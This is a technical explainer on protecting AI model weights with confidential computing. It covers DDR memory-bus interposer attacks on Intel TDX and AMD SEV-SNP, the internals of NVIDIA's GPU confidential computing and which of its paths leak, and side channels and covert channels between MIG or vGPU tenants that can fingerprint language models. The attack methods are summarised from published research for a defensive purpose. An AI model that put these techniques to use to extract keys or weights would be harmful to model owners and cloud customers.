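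The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with an interposer. The researchers could also interfere with VMs protected by AMD SEV-SNP, but they describe forging attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on SEV-SNP "more limited".

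| Attack | Memory and method | TDX | SEV-SNP | Missing protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | False module capacity creates aliases at boot | Blocked by a check at boot | Forged attestation; AMD has added a check | Integrity and freshness |
| WireTap | DDR4, passive reading | Not available on the affected processors | Not demonstrated | Randomised encryption |
| Battering RAM | DDR4, aliases switched on after boot | Not available on the affected processors | Replay and forged attestation | Integrity and freshness |
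| TEE.fail | DDR5, passive reading | Stolen certification key; forged quotes | Stolen keys from software inside a VM | Randomised encryption |
| DDRop | DDR5, dropped writes | Debug access under logical integrity; forged measurement in both modes | Interference with VMs; no forged attestation reported | Freshness |

### Is physical access part of the threat?

AMD and Intel have responded to these attacks in much the same way. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and AMD told Goodin that data centres have other layers of security. Intel also considers TEE.fail out of scope, and its spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. Both companies took the same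 position on DDRop.

The researchers reply that confidential computing promises to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could reach a server. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the same objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025). HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that the chip makers excluded physical access "when it's the entire point".

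AMD and Intel published these limits before the attacks appeared, but much of the industry describes the technology differently. Goodin found that NVIDIA, Meta and Anthropic had all claimed protection against physical access or attacks, and counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. Customers who relied on those descriptions had reason to think they were protected against physical access.

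The exclusion also leaves a gap in attestation. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". A confidential VM can still stop intruders and administrators who work remotely, which helps customers who trust the provider's building. It gives customers who do not trust the provider at all much less protection than the usual description of the technology suggests.

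### What helps

Checks at boot are worth requiring because they stop BadRAM with little overhead. They do nothing against the other four attacks, which either read the bus passively or start interfering after boot.

Cryptographic integrity in TDX is also worth requiring where the provider offers it, because it prevents a DDRop attacker from corrupting another trust domain. It does not stop replay, forged measurements or passive reading.

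TEE.fail suggests that software store sensitive data next to a counter that starts at a random value, so that equal data no longer gives equal ciphertext. If the counter takes up half of each encrypted block, the data needs twice the memory. That is practical for a few keys but would turn 140 GB of weights into 280 GB. The counter also does not help against DDRop, because an old block still decrypts correctly with its old counter.

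A complete defense would encrypt memory with a counter for every line and use an integrity check that covers the counters, since an attacker could otherwise replay those too. Intel's original SGX, which ran on PC processors, worked roughly this way but protected only a few hundred megabytes. A server with 1 TB of memory has about 17 billion lines of 64 bytes, so 8-byte counters would take up 128 GB. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors. Customers will therefore have to wait for new hardware.

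Until then, the most useful protection is a guarded building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that an outsider cannot just walk into a Google data centre and attach an interposer. An insider could, and the post estimates that TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, while Goodin estimates three. Guards and cameras make this harder, but they do not help if a government orders the provider to carry out the attack itself.

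A customer also needs to know that the server is in that building. Some services now verify a machine's location or keep a list of approved processors. These checks help against TEE.fail because each machine has its own certification key. A key stolen from a server elsewhere still produces valid quotes, but they identify a processor that is not on the list, so the attacker would have to tamper with a listed machine. Secret Network adopted a list of this kind after WireTap and stopped accepting new nodes.

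### A large cloud and a customer's own site

The company with the 70-billion-parameter model faces a fairly low risk of physical attack at a large cloud provider, which has a reputation to protect, controls access to its buildings and has little reason to steal one customer's weights. The remaining physical risks are an insider, a tampered delivery or a government order. If the company accepts these risks, SEV-SNP or TDX still protects against the more common problem of a remote host takeover.

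If the company instead sells its model to a bank that wants to run it on the bank's servers, the company has to hide the weights from the bank. The bank controls access to the room, can take as long as it likes and can use equipment too large for a briefcase. Checking the processor against an approved list confirms only that the server is in the bank's building, which doesn't protect the weights from the bank.

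In this case, confidential computing still makes copying the weights harder than on an ordinary server, since the bank would need someone able and willing to attack the bank's own machine. But the equipment costs between $159 and $1,000, which is little compared with the value of a model that was expensive to train. The company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the bank, or keep its most valuable models in a data centre the bank does not control.

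## Extending protection to the GPU

SEV-SNP and TDX protect a model in the processor's memory, but a language model does nearly all its computing on the GPU. In the running example, the confidential VM decrypts the weights in private memory and then sends 17.5 GB of them to each GPU over PCIe, where a probe on the link could record them. On an ordinary server, the host's software could also read them from the GPU without a probe. A GPU's control registers and memory appear to the rest of the server as address ranges, called BARs after the base address registers that define them, and the host's software can read and write these ranges even after it has assigned the GPU to a VM.

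GPU-CC, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation (including the H100), encrypts the traffic on the link and blocks the host's access to the GPU. It still depends on the confidential VM, which runs the driver that configures the GPU. The weights and prompts also pass through the VM's memory, so an attacker who gets into the VM also gets what is on the GPU. Getting into the VM may not take an exploit. Many companies use Kubernetes to run programs across groups of servers, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential VM with a standard command. They address this by releasing keys only to an application that has passed attestation and by turning off memory dumps in the guest's kernel.

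NVIDIA has published overviews of GPU-CC but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. For their 2026 MLSys paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed software from outside, then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but they could give only one GPU to a confidential VM because GPU-CC did not yet support more on that machine.

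### Starting the GPU's security processors

The H100 contains several small processors and engines that manage the rest of the chip. Four kinds matter for GPU-CC:

- The **Foundation Security Processor (FSP)** starts first and checks other firmware.
- The **GPU System Processor (GSP)** handles set-up and resource management, and communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver.
- **SEC2**, the secure processor, verifies commands and wipes memory. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it.
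- The **copy engines** move large amounts of data and have their own AES hardware.

They start in a fixed order:

1. The FSP's permanent boot code checks the FSP's firmware. On boards that have a separate security chip, that chip checks it too.
2. The driver in the VM places the GSP's firmware in ordinary shared memory. It sends the FSP the location, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
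3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature and runs it.
4. That first part loads the main GSP firmware, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite. This happens inside the chip, where they could not observe it.

The firmware sits in memory that the host can change, but the signature checks stop the host from substituting its own version. They also stop an administrator from flashing malicious firmware onto the GPU. They do not prove that the firmware is current, because an old version with a known flaw also carries a valid signature.

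According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP switches on GPU-CC, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing so. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, because a customer has to trust both. They suspect that NVIDIA is moving functions from one to the other, because the driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on the newer Blackwell generation.

### One handshake and 44 keys

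The VM and the GPU next agree on encryption keys using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. The driver opens a session with the GSP, and the two perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each sends a public value and combines the other's value with its own secret to compute the same master secret. The host carries these messages but cannot derive the master secret from them.

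The two sides then derive a separate key for each kind of traffic:

| Component | Keys | Traffic they protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands from user programs (2), from the kernel (2) and for wiping memory (2); in each pair, one key encrypts and one signs |
| Copy engines | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels (user and kernel) |

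The GPU destroys its keys when it resets, so an attacker who recorded the traffic cannot later decrypt it with keys recovered from the chip.

A key exchange alone would not reveal a host posing as the GPU, so the VM also checks a report that the GPU signs with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until the customer or NVIDIA's attestation software marks the GPU as ready. A development mode, which opens the GPU's performance counters to programmers, marks the GPU as ready automatically. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, but the company would notice the mode only if it ran the check.

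### What the host can still read

Turning on GPU-CC also turns on a firewall between the GPU and PCIe. One part, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 Decoupler, blocks access to most of the control registers. The other blocks direct access to the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that holds the customer's data. The region can cover about 90% of the memory, or 72 GB on an 80 GB H100. Once a program on the GPU has used the region, the hardware prevents that program from accessing memory outside it, so a faulty program cannot write the weights to an unprotected area. A copy engine can move data out, but encrypts it first.

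Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the whole 16 MB register range from the host, four bytes at a time, with GPU-CC off and then on. Each scan made about 4.2 million reads:

| Result of the read | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable fields fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA says it leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not documented what they all do, and the researchers ask it to explain why each is necessary. A zero in the scan could mean that the firewall blocked a register or that no register exists at that address. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can write to.

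The firewall also covers other routes. Servers have a management controller, a separate computer that lets technicians inspect and update the hardware remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that GPU-CC limits this controller to basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and performance counters, because a host could use the counters to infer what a program is doing.

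### Readable weights inside the package

The weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the protected region. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the same study, that GPU-CC protects this memory only through access control. CPU memory sits on removable modules, but the H100's memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU chip. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections between the layers, with a high risk of destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

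Leaving the GPU's memory unencrypted is a reasonable choice against a physical attacker, who could much more easily attack the processor's memory with a $159 interposer. But it leaves the firewall as the customer's only defence against software attacks. A host that got around the firewall could read the weights directly, whereas a host that reads a SEV-SNP guest's memory gets ciphertext.

NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic where the packaging does not protect it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory outside the GPU package, and according to NVIDIA's release notes, the card encrypts transfers to and from that memory.

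Unencrypted data could also reach the next customer, because the host can detach the GPU from one VM and assign it to another at any time. To prevent this, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory during a reset, before that memory becomes visible on the bus again.

### Through the staging buffer

SEV-SNP and TDX normally bar devices from a VM's private memory, so the VM and the GPU exchange data through a staging buffer in shared memory. The company's VM would load the weights as follows:

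1. The VM decrypts part of the weights file in private memory, using the weights key.
2. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the data again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region.

Answers return the same way in reverse. Both directions use AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Slightly simplified, the encryption is

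C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

where P is the data, K is the session key, S generates a stream of random-looking bits, and IV, the initialization vector, is a 96-bit number that changes with every message. The sender also attaches an authentication tag.

This gives stronger protection than the processor's memory encryption. Sending the same data twice produces different ciphertext, so an attacker cannot build a dictionary. The tag reveals any alteration. The receiver chooses the IV from its own count of messages, so a replayed message is checked against the wrong IV and rejected. These protections add little overhead because a stream of messages needs only a running count at each end, instead of a counter for every line of memory.

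The scheme fails if an IV repeats under the same key, because then C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, and anyone who knows one message can work out the other. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys before that happens, but in the August 2025 release this did not work on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that connects eight Hopper GPUs. In the eight-GPU mode, an application that uses up its IVs crashes, which is better than reusing one, but the customer has to restart the VM to get new keys.

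One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. The staging buffer achieves this for PCIe, where a probe can capture only AES-GCM ciphertext. TEE.fail has shown that the goal is not met for DDR memory. The session keys are in the VM's private memory, so an attacker who could recover them with a DDR probe could also decrypt the PCIe traffic.

Existing code mostly runs on a confidential GPU without changes, as NVIDIA says it should, but the company's release notes list exceptions in CUDA, its platform for running programs on its GPUs. One is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. It conflicts with the design because it would give an untrusted device access to the protected region.

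### Six paths across the link

The VM and the GPU exchange much more than weights and prompts. NVIDIA added encryption to an existing set of mechanisms, each with its own format, and Gu and colleagues found six separate paths. They examined each for anything the host could read or change:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Positions in the queue, sequence numbers and sizes; it can change the positions |
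| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks that the driver reads or writes | Transfer times, which reveal large transfers |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses by programs | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move data between processor and GPU memory | The queue and completion signals of the SEC2 channel that sets up the others |
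| Memory wiping | Commands that erase freed GPU memory | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, program code and launch settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first path has the clearest exposure. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers readable. A host can find them through a table of addresses that the driver keeps in shared memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can scan memory for a page that starts with that page's address. The table leads to the command queues, where the size of an entry can reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

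The host can also change the numbers that mark the next command to read or write. The researchers say this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They do not show such an attack succeeding. The commands deal with set-up and resource management, so a host that watches them learns about the VM's activity, not the model. The researchers recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers as well.

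The timing signal on the second path is weaker. The team logged all 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the command took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that times the commands could tell large transfers from small ones. NVIDIA could hide the difference by making every transfer take the same time or by adding random delays.

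The signals on the SEC2 paths are exposed because SEC2 cannot encrypt. The driver signs its commands to SEC2, so the host cannot alter them without detection and should also be unable to redirect the queue to other commands. But SEC2 cannot protect the signal it sends back when it finishes, so a host could falsely signal that a wipe is complete. The damage should be limited while GPU-CC gives whole GPUs to one VM, because the freed memory normally goes back to the same customer.

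The company cares most about the sixth path, but the researchers could see least of it. They saw the CUDA software request session keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions in OpenSSL. This is consistent with NVIDIA's statement that it encrypts everything entering or leaving the GPU, but does not confirm it, because the code that moves the data and launches programs is closed source. The researchers call their account of how CUDA protects weights, program code and launch settings speculation.

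Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper includes no reply from the company. Newer drivers have separate keys for the memory-wiping commands, whereas older ones reused a general key. One of the new keys is an encryption key that is not yet used, so the researchers suspect NVIDIA plans to encrypt those commands later. The researchers did not obtain any weights or prompts through the exposures.

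### More than one GPU

The 140 GB model does not fit on one H100. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, but the model would not fit there either if the protected region takes up only about 90% of that. The company therefore needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and through switches called NVSwitches. These results depend on the users' prompts, so they need protection too.

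The first GPU-CC software allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, which assigns all eight and their four NVSwitches to a single confidential VM. According to NVIDIA, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Traffic over PCIe still passes through encrypted staging buffers, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

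No other customer can use those GPUs or switches while the VM has them, so the unencrypted links mainly expose data to someone who can tap the hardware. The bank in the earlier example could do so, because it would run the company's model on its own servers.

NVLink encryption needs a key for every pair of GPUs that exchange data, which makes 28 pairs in an eight-GPU server. As Gu and colleagues describe the software approach, the sending GPU encrypts the data into a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU copies and decrypts it. The extra work slows the exchange. Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in the link itself that runs at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

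Software support arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed only single-GPU support. A forum user later confirmed that an eight-GPU B200 server worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the B200 and B300 servers as supporting encryption across up to eight GPUs. The company tested a B300 server with driver 595.71.05, dated 28 April 2026 in NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

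| Configuration | GPUs per VM | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA has announced protection for a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reported from the CES trade show in January that the Vera Rubin NVL72 would have "rack-scale confidential computing", with systems available from partners in the second half of 2026. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so this would help companies whose models need more than eight. This launch claim is weaker evidence than the release notes and independent tests behind the H100. Customers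 planning to rely on it should first check which modes NVIDIA's driver release notes list for Rubin.

### Letting the GPU into private memory

The staging buffer slows transfers, because software in the VM has to encrypt and copy everything it sends to the GPU and decrypt everything that comes back. It also requires NVIDIA to find and protect every structure that the driver places in shared memory, and the six paths show how easily some are left unprotected. The alternative is to let the GPU read and write the VM's private memory directly.

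The standard for this is TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol). It works with SPDM, which authenticates the device, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. A GPU would join a confidential VM in four steps:

1. The host uses SPDM to ask a trusted component inside the GPU for its identity and firmware measurements.
2. A trusted component on the processor's side, the TEE security manager, checks them against its policy and passes the evidence to the VM.
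3. The VM decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it does, the GPU can access the VM's private memory, and IDE protects the data on the link.

The processor must also support this, and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. In Intel's TDX Connect, the TDX module controls how the GPU's memory requests translate to private addresses. The T-bit in each PCIe packet identifies trusted traffic. In AMD's SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O), the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes and uses it to decide what the device may access.

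Direct access should remove much of the exposure that Gu and colleagues found, since the driver could keep its command queues and completion signals in private memory. But it also makes the GPU part of the VM's trusted computing base. Compromised GPU firmware can read only what the VM sends it when a staging buffer is used, but with direct access, a firmware flaw could expose anything in the private memory the GPU can reach, perhaps including the weights key.

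NVIDIA's white paper lists TDISP as an option in its current Blackwell modes on compatible systems, but elsewhere calls it a future alternative. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver 590 that, as of early 2026, both Hopper and Blackwell supported only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add the rest in later versions.

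NVIDIA's B300 test probably used staging buffers too. It ran Linux 6.17 on the host and 6.8 in the guest, both older than 6.19, although a vendor can add features to its own copy of an older kernel. NVIDIA also lists reduced bandwidth between the processor and the GPU among the overheads of GPU-CC in that test. A company using these releases should therefore plan for staging buffers, even if its processor and GPU are both advertised as TDISP-ready.

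## NVIDIA MIG: dividing one GPU between users

GPU-CC assigns whole GPUs to one confidential VM. This suits a model that fills eight GPUs, but not the company's small filter model, which checks prompts before they reach the main model. If the filter has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, its weights take 6 GB, and most of an 80 GB H100 would go unused. MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation in 2020, lets the provider sell the rest of the GPU to other customers.

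### Taking turns on a GPU

By default, a scheduler in an NVIDIA GPU gives each program a time slice, and only one program runs at a time. Each program has its own page tables, so it cannot directly address another program's memory, but all programs share the same caches.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on a GPU at the same time, with software limits on how much of the chip each may use. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) points out that the programs still share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) warns against using MPS for customers who don't trust each other, because it runs everyone's work in a single GPU context (roughly, one process) and a fault in one program can affect the others.

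NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, is meant for sharing a GPU between separate customers. A manager program in the hypervisor gives each VM a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and the VMs take turns on the compute units. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues had found no cloud provider that shared GPUs between customers in this way. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang have since named Microsoft Azure, Vultr, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud as providers that do.

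| Method | Compute units | GPU memory | Level-2 cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns | Common pool | Shared |
| MPS | Programs run together under software limits | Common pool with limits | Shared |
| vGPU | VMs take turns | Fixed part for each VM | Shared |
| MIG | Each instance has its own | Each instance has its own | Each instance has its own slices |

### Spying on the previous turn

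VMs that take turns on a GPU leave traces in the chip. An attack that Jin and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations so that the chip does not have to look them up in the page tables again. NVIDIA's GPUs have three levels of TLB, and all the compute units share the last one.

The attacker rents a VM on the same GPU as the victim and needs no special privileges. The attack uses an old technique called Prime+Probe:

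1. During its own turn, the attacker's program fills sets of the last-level TLB with its own translations.
2. The victim's program runs and displaces some of them.
3. On its next turn, the attacker's program uses its translations again and times them. A slow one shows that the victim used that set.

Filling the TLB was the hard part, because CUDA allocates memory under vGPU in 2 MB pages and one TLB entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, or 32 MB. The last-level TLB on the A10 GPU that the researchers tested has 256 sets of 8 entries, so an attacker would need 32 MB × 8 × 256 = 64 GB of memory to be sure of reaching every set. A VM on a shared A10 usually gets 4 to 12 GB. The researchers found that memory allocated through the graphics interface Vulkan comes in 64 KB pages and keeps that page size when a program imports it into CUDA. With these smaller pages, the attacker needs only 2 GB, which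 fits in the VM's memory.

Jin and colleagues used the attack to detect hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2, and to identify web pages that virtual desktop users were visiting, with up to 91% accuracy. They did not test language models. NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug and lifted its embargo in March 2025, but told the researchers that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

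### What MIG divides

MIG gives each customer separate hardware instead of having customers take turns on the same hardware. When a program reads data from GPU memory, the request leaves a compute unit, crosses an on-chip network called the crossbar, and reaches a slice of the level-2 (L2) cache. If the data is not there, the request continues through a memory controller to the memory itself. Each MIG instance has its own compute units, crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and memory channels, so two instances should never share any part of this path. According to Miao and colleagues, each instance also has its own copy engines and video engines.

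*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reviews earlier GPU attacks that used caches, arithmetic units, memory components or scheduling. It concludes that most of them fail between MIG instances because the attacker and the victim no longer share the resource the attack relies on.

Instances still share the PCIe link to the processor, and on Ampere GPUs they share the last-level TLB. Attacks have exploited both. A few operations also act on all L2 slices, whichever instance they come from.

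Providers can combine MIG with vGPU. NVIDIA describes this as dividing the hardware between instances and dividing time within each instance. Two VMs in the same instance would therefore take turns on the same caches, as on a GPU without MIG, so a customer should ask whether a provider combines the two. Since version 19.0, NVIDIA's vGPU software has supported such instances for graphics as well as computing work.

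### An 80 GB H100 in slices

Providers can create MIG instances only in fixed sizes, which NVIDIA calls profiles (NVIDIA, 2025). MIG divides the H100's compute units into seven parts and its memory into eight. A profile's name gives its number of compute parts and its memory size, so 2g.20gb has two compute parts and 20 GB.

The last column below shows the largest model that fits, assuming 16-bit weights and about a fifth of the memory left free for the model's working data.

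| Profile | Share of compute | Memory | Most instances per GPU | Largest model, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1g.10gb | 1/7 | 10 GB | 7 | 4 billion parameters |
| 1g.20gb | 1/7 | 20 GB | 4 | 8 billion |
| 2g.20gb | 2/7 | 20 GB | 3 | 8 billion |
| 3g.40gb | 3/7 | 40 GB | 2 | 16 billion |
| 4g.40gb | 4/7 | 40 GB | 1 | 16 billion |
| 7g.80gb | All | 80 GB | 1 | 32 billion |

Providers can mix instance sizes. One 4g.40gb instance and one 3g.40gb instance use the whole chip, whereas seven of the smallest instances leave 10 GB of memory unused. The company's 3-billion-parameter filter fits in the smallest instance, with about 4 GB left over.

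The 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, so it does not fit in any slice. If the company rented a 20 GB slice on each of eight GPUs and put 17.5 GB of the weights in each, the eight parts would have to exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). MIG on the H100 does not support direct transfers between GPUs.

Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would shrink them to 35 GB, leaving 5 GB of a 40 GB slice for everything else, including the data the model keeps for each conversation. That might be enough for a test with one user, but a busy service would soon run out of memory. The compression can also make the answers worse.

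### What the host can still read

MIG separates tenants from each other, not from the provider. The host's driver can still read every instance's memory.

Zhang and colleagues showed that this takes little effort. While studying the TLB for their 2023 paper, they built a tool on top of NVIDIA's official driver to copy the contents of GPU memory. The copy contained the page tables of every program running on the GPU, which show where each program's data is. A provider, or an intruder with control of the host, could use the same method to find the filter's weights and the prompts it is checking. GPU-CC's firewall blocks this kind of access.

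### A shared TLB on Ampere GPUs

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues describe what they believe was the first attack on MIG. They examined the TLB because NVIDIA had published nothing about how MIG handles it, although it had documented how MIG divides the caches, memory controllers, crossbar ports and memory channels.

Researchers had to work out the structure of the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB) without documentation. They let the GPU load a translation into the TLB, then changed the matching page table entry without invalidating the TLB entry. After accessing other addresses, they used the first address again. The GPU would use the old translation if its entry was still in the TLB, and the new one if the other accesses had evicted it. Repeating this with many combinations of addresses revealed the number of sets and entries and the rules that assign an address to a set.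 It also showed that all MIG instances share the same last-level TLB.

The researchers used this to build a covert channel, in which a sender in one instance and a receiver in another communicate by competing for TLB entries. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG instances, the channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. While neural networks were training on the GPU, it still carried more than 25 kilobits per second with over 99.5% accuracy.

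A covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, such as malicious code hidden in a software library the company installed. The channel matters most when the company has blocked its filter from sending data over the network. At 31 kilobits per second, the hidden code could send a 256-bit key in about 8 milliseconds. Sending the filter's 6 GB of weights would take around 18 days, so a key is again the better target.

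The channel is much weaker without a cooperating program. Each instance has upper-level TLBs large enough for most of its work, so ordinary programs seldom use the shared level. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was running. Gu, Levine and colleagues note that an attacker can identify a particular model this way only while the victim is loading it.

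Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had heard nothing further when they published. They proposed and built their own mitigation. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has closed the TLB side channel on Hopper GPUs.

### Contention on the PCIe link

In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that MIG instances also share the PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Each instance has its own copy engines, but they all send data over this link and share its bandwidth dynamically, so heavy traffic from one instance slows the others. A sender in one instance can signal by moving data or staying idle, and a receiver in another can detect the signal by timing its own transfers.

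An attacker can also watch the PCIe link of a victim who is not cooperating, but learns something only if the victim uses the link heavily. Gu, Levine and colleagues point out that earlier PCIe attacks assumed the victim was training a model, or running one too large for GPU memory, so that the software kept swapping parts of it in and out. The company's filter fits in its slice, so after loading, only short prompts and results cross the link, and other devices on it add noise.

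*Veiled Pathways* also demonstrates leaks through the GPU's memory frequency and its video and image engines. The tests used MPS, which leaves the engines shared.

### Memory barriers that cross the partition

Gu, Levine and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2026) studied the L2 cache, which MIG does partition. On an 80 GB H100 without GPU-CC, they ran a program in one MIG instance that only counted upwards, so it had almost no reason to use the L2 cache. They ran various workloads in another instance and checked how many L2 requests NVIDIA's profiling tool attributed to the counting program.

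The tool reported about 2,000 requests when the other instance was idle and about 43,000 when it repeatedly launched small GPU functions, which CUDA calls kernels. Nearly all of the additional requests were memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Ordinary reads and writes in the other instance had no effect on the count.

The researchers believe that NVIDIA's driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and that each barrier triggers an operation in the L2 slices of every instance. To test this, they ran a program that issued barriers directly. Barriers meant for the whole GPU or system appeared in the other instance's measurements, but barriers limited to one group of threads did not. Copying memory, freeing memory, and starting and ending a CUDA program also produced barriers.

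The profiling tool needs privileges that an attacker normally lacks, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. They had about 12,000 threads read data from the L2 cache at once. Kernel launches in the other instance slowed these reads by 0.6% on average, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. They then tried LD.STRONG.GPU, a read instruction that NVIDIA does not document and that seems to enforce stricter ordering. It slowed by only 0.7%, or about 11 cycles in 1,570, but its timing was so steady that the measurements with and without launches barely overlapped. Any tenant can run this instruction and time it.

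As a covert channel, the effect carries up to 1.57 kilobits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about a sixth of a second to send, while the filter's weights would take almost a year. Noise from other tenants slows the channel, but it still carried 0.77 kilobits per second with two other workloads launching kernels 3,000 times a second.

### What a neighbour can learn about a language model

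Unlike the TLB attack, this one reveals information about a victim who is just running a model. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. Operations take different amounts of time, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that depends on the model's design.

Gu, Levine and colleagues tested whether this pattern identifies the model:

1. They chose 20 language models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and ran each with varying prompts.
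2. From the neighbouring instance, they recorded 300 timing traces per model. Each lasted 3 seconds, with one measurement every 0.2 milliseconds.
3. They trained a small neural network to recognise the model from its trace, and tested it on traces that it had not seen.

The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 94.28%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The result depends on the attacker having a list that includes the victim's model. If the company designed its own filter, an attacker could not have recorded it in advance. If it adapted an open model without changing its structure, the launch pattern would probably stay much the same, and the attacker could recognise the original. That would help the attacker look for prompts that the original is known to handle badly.

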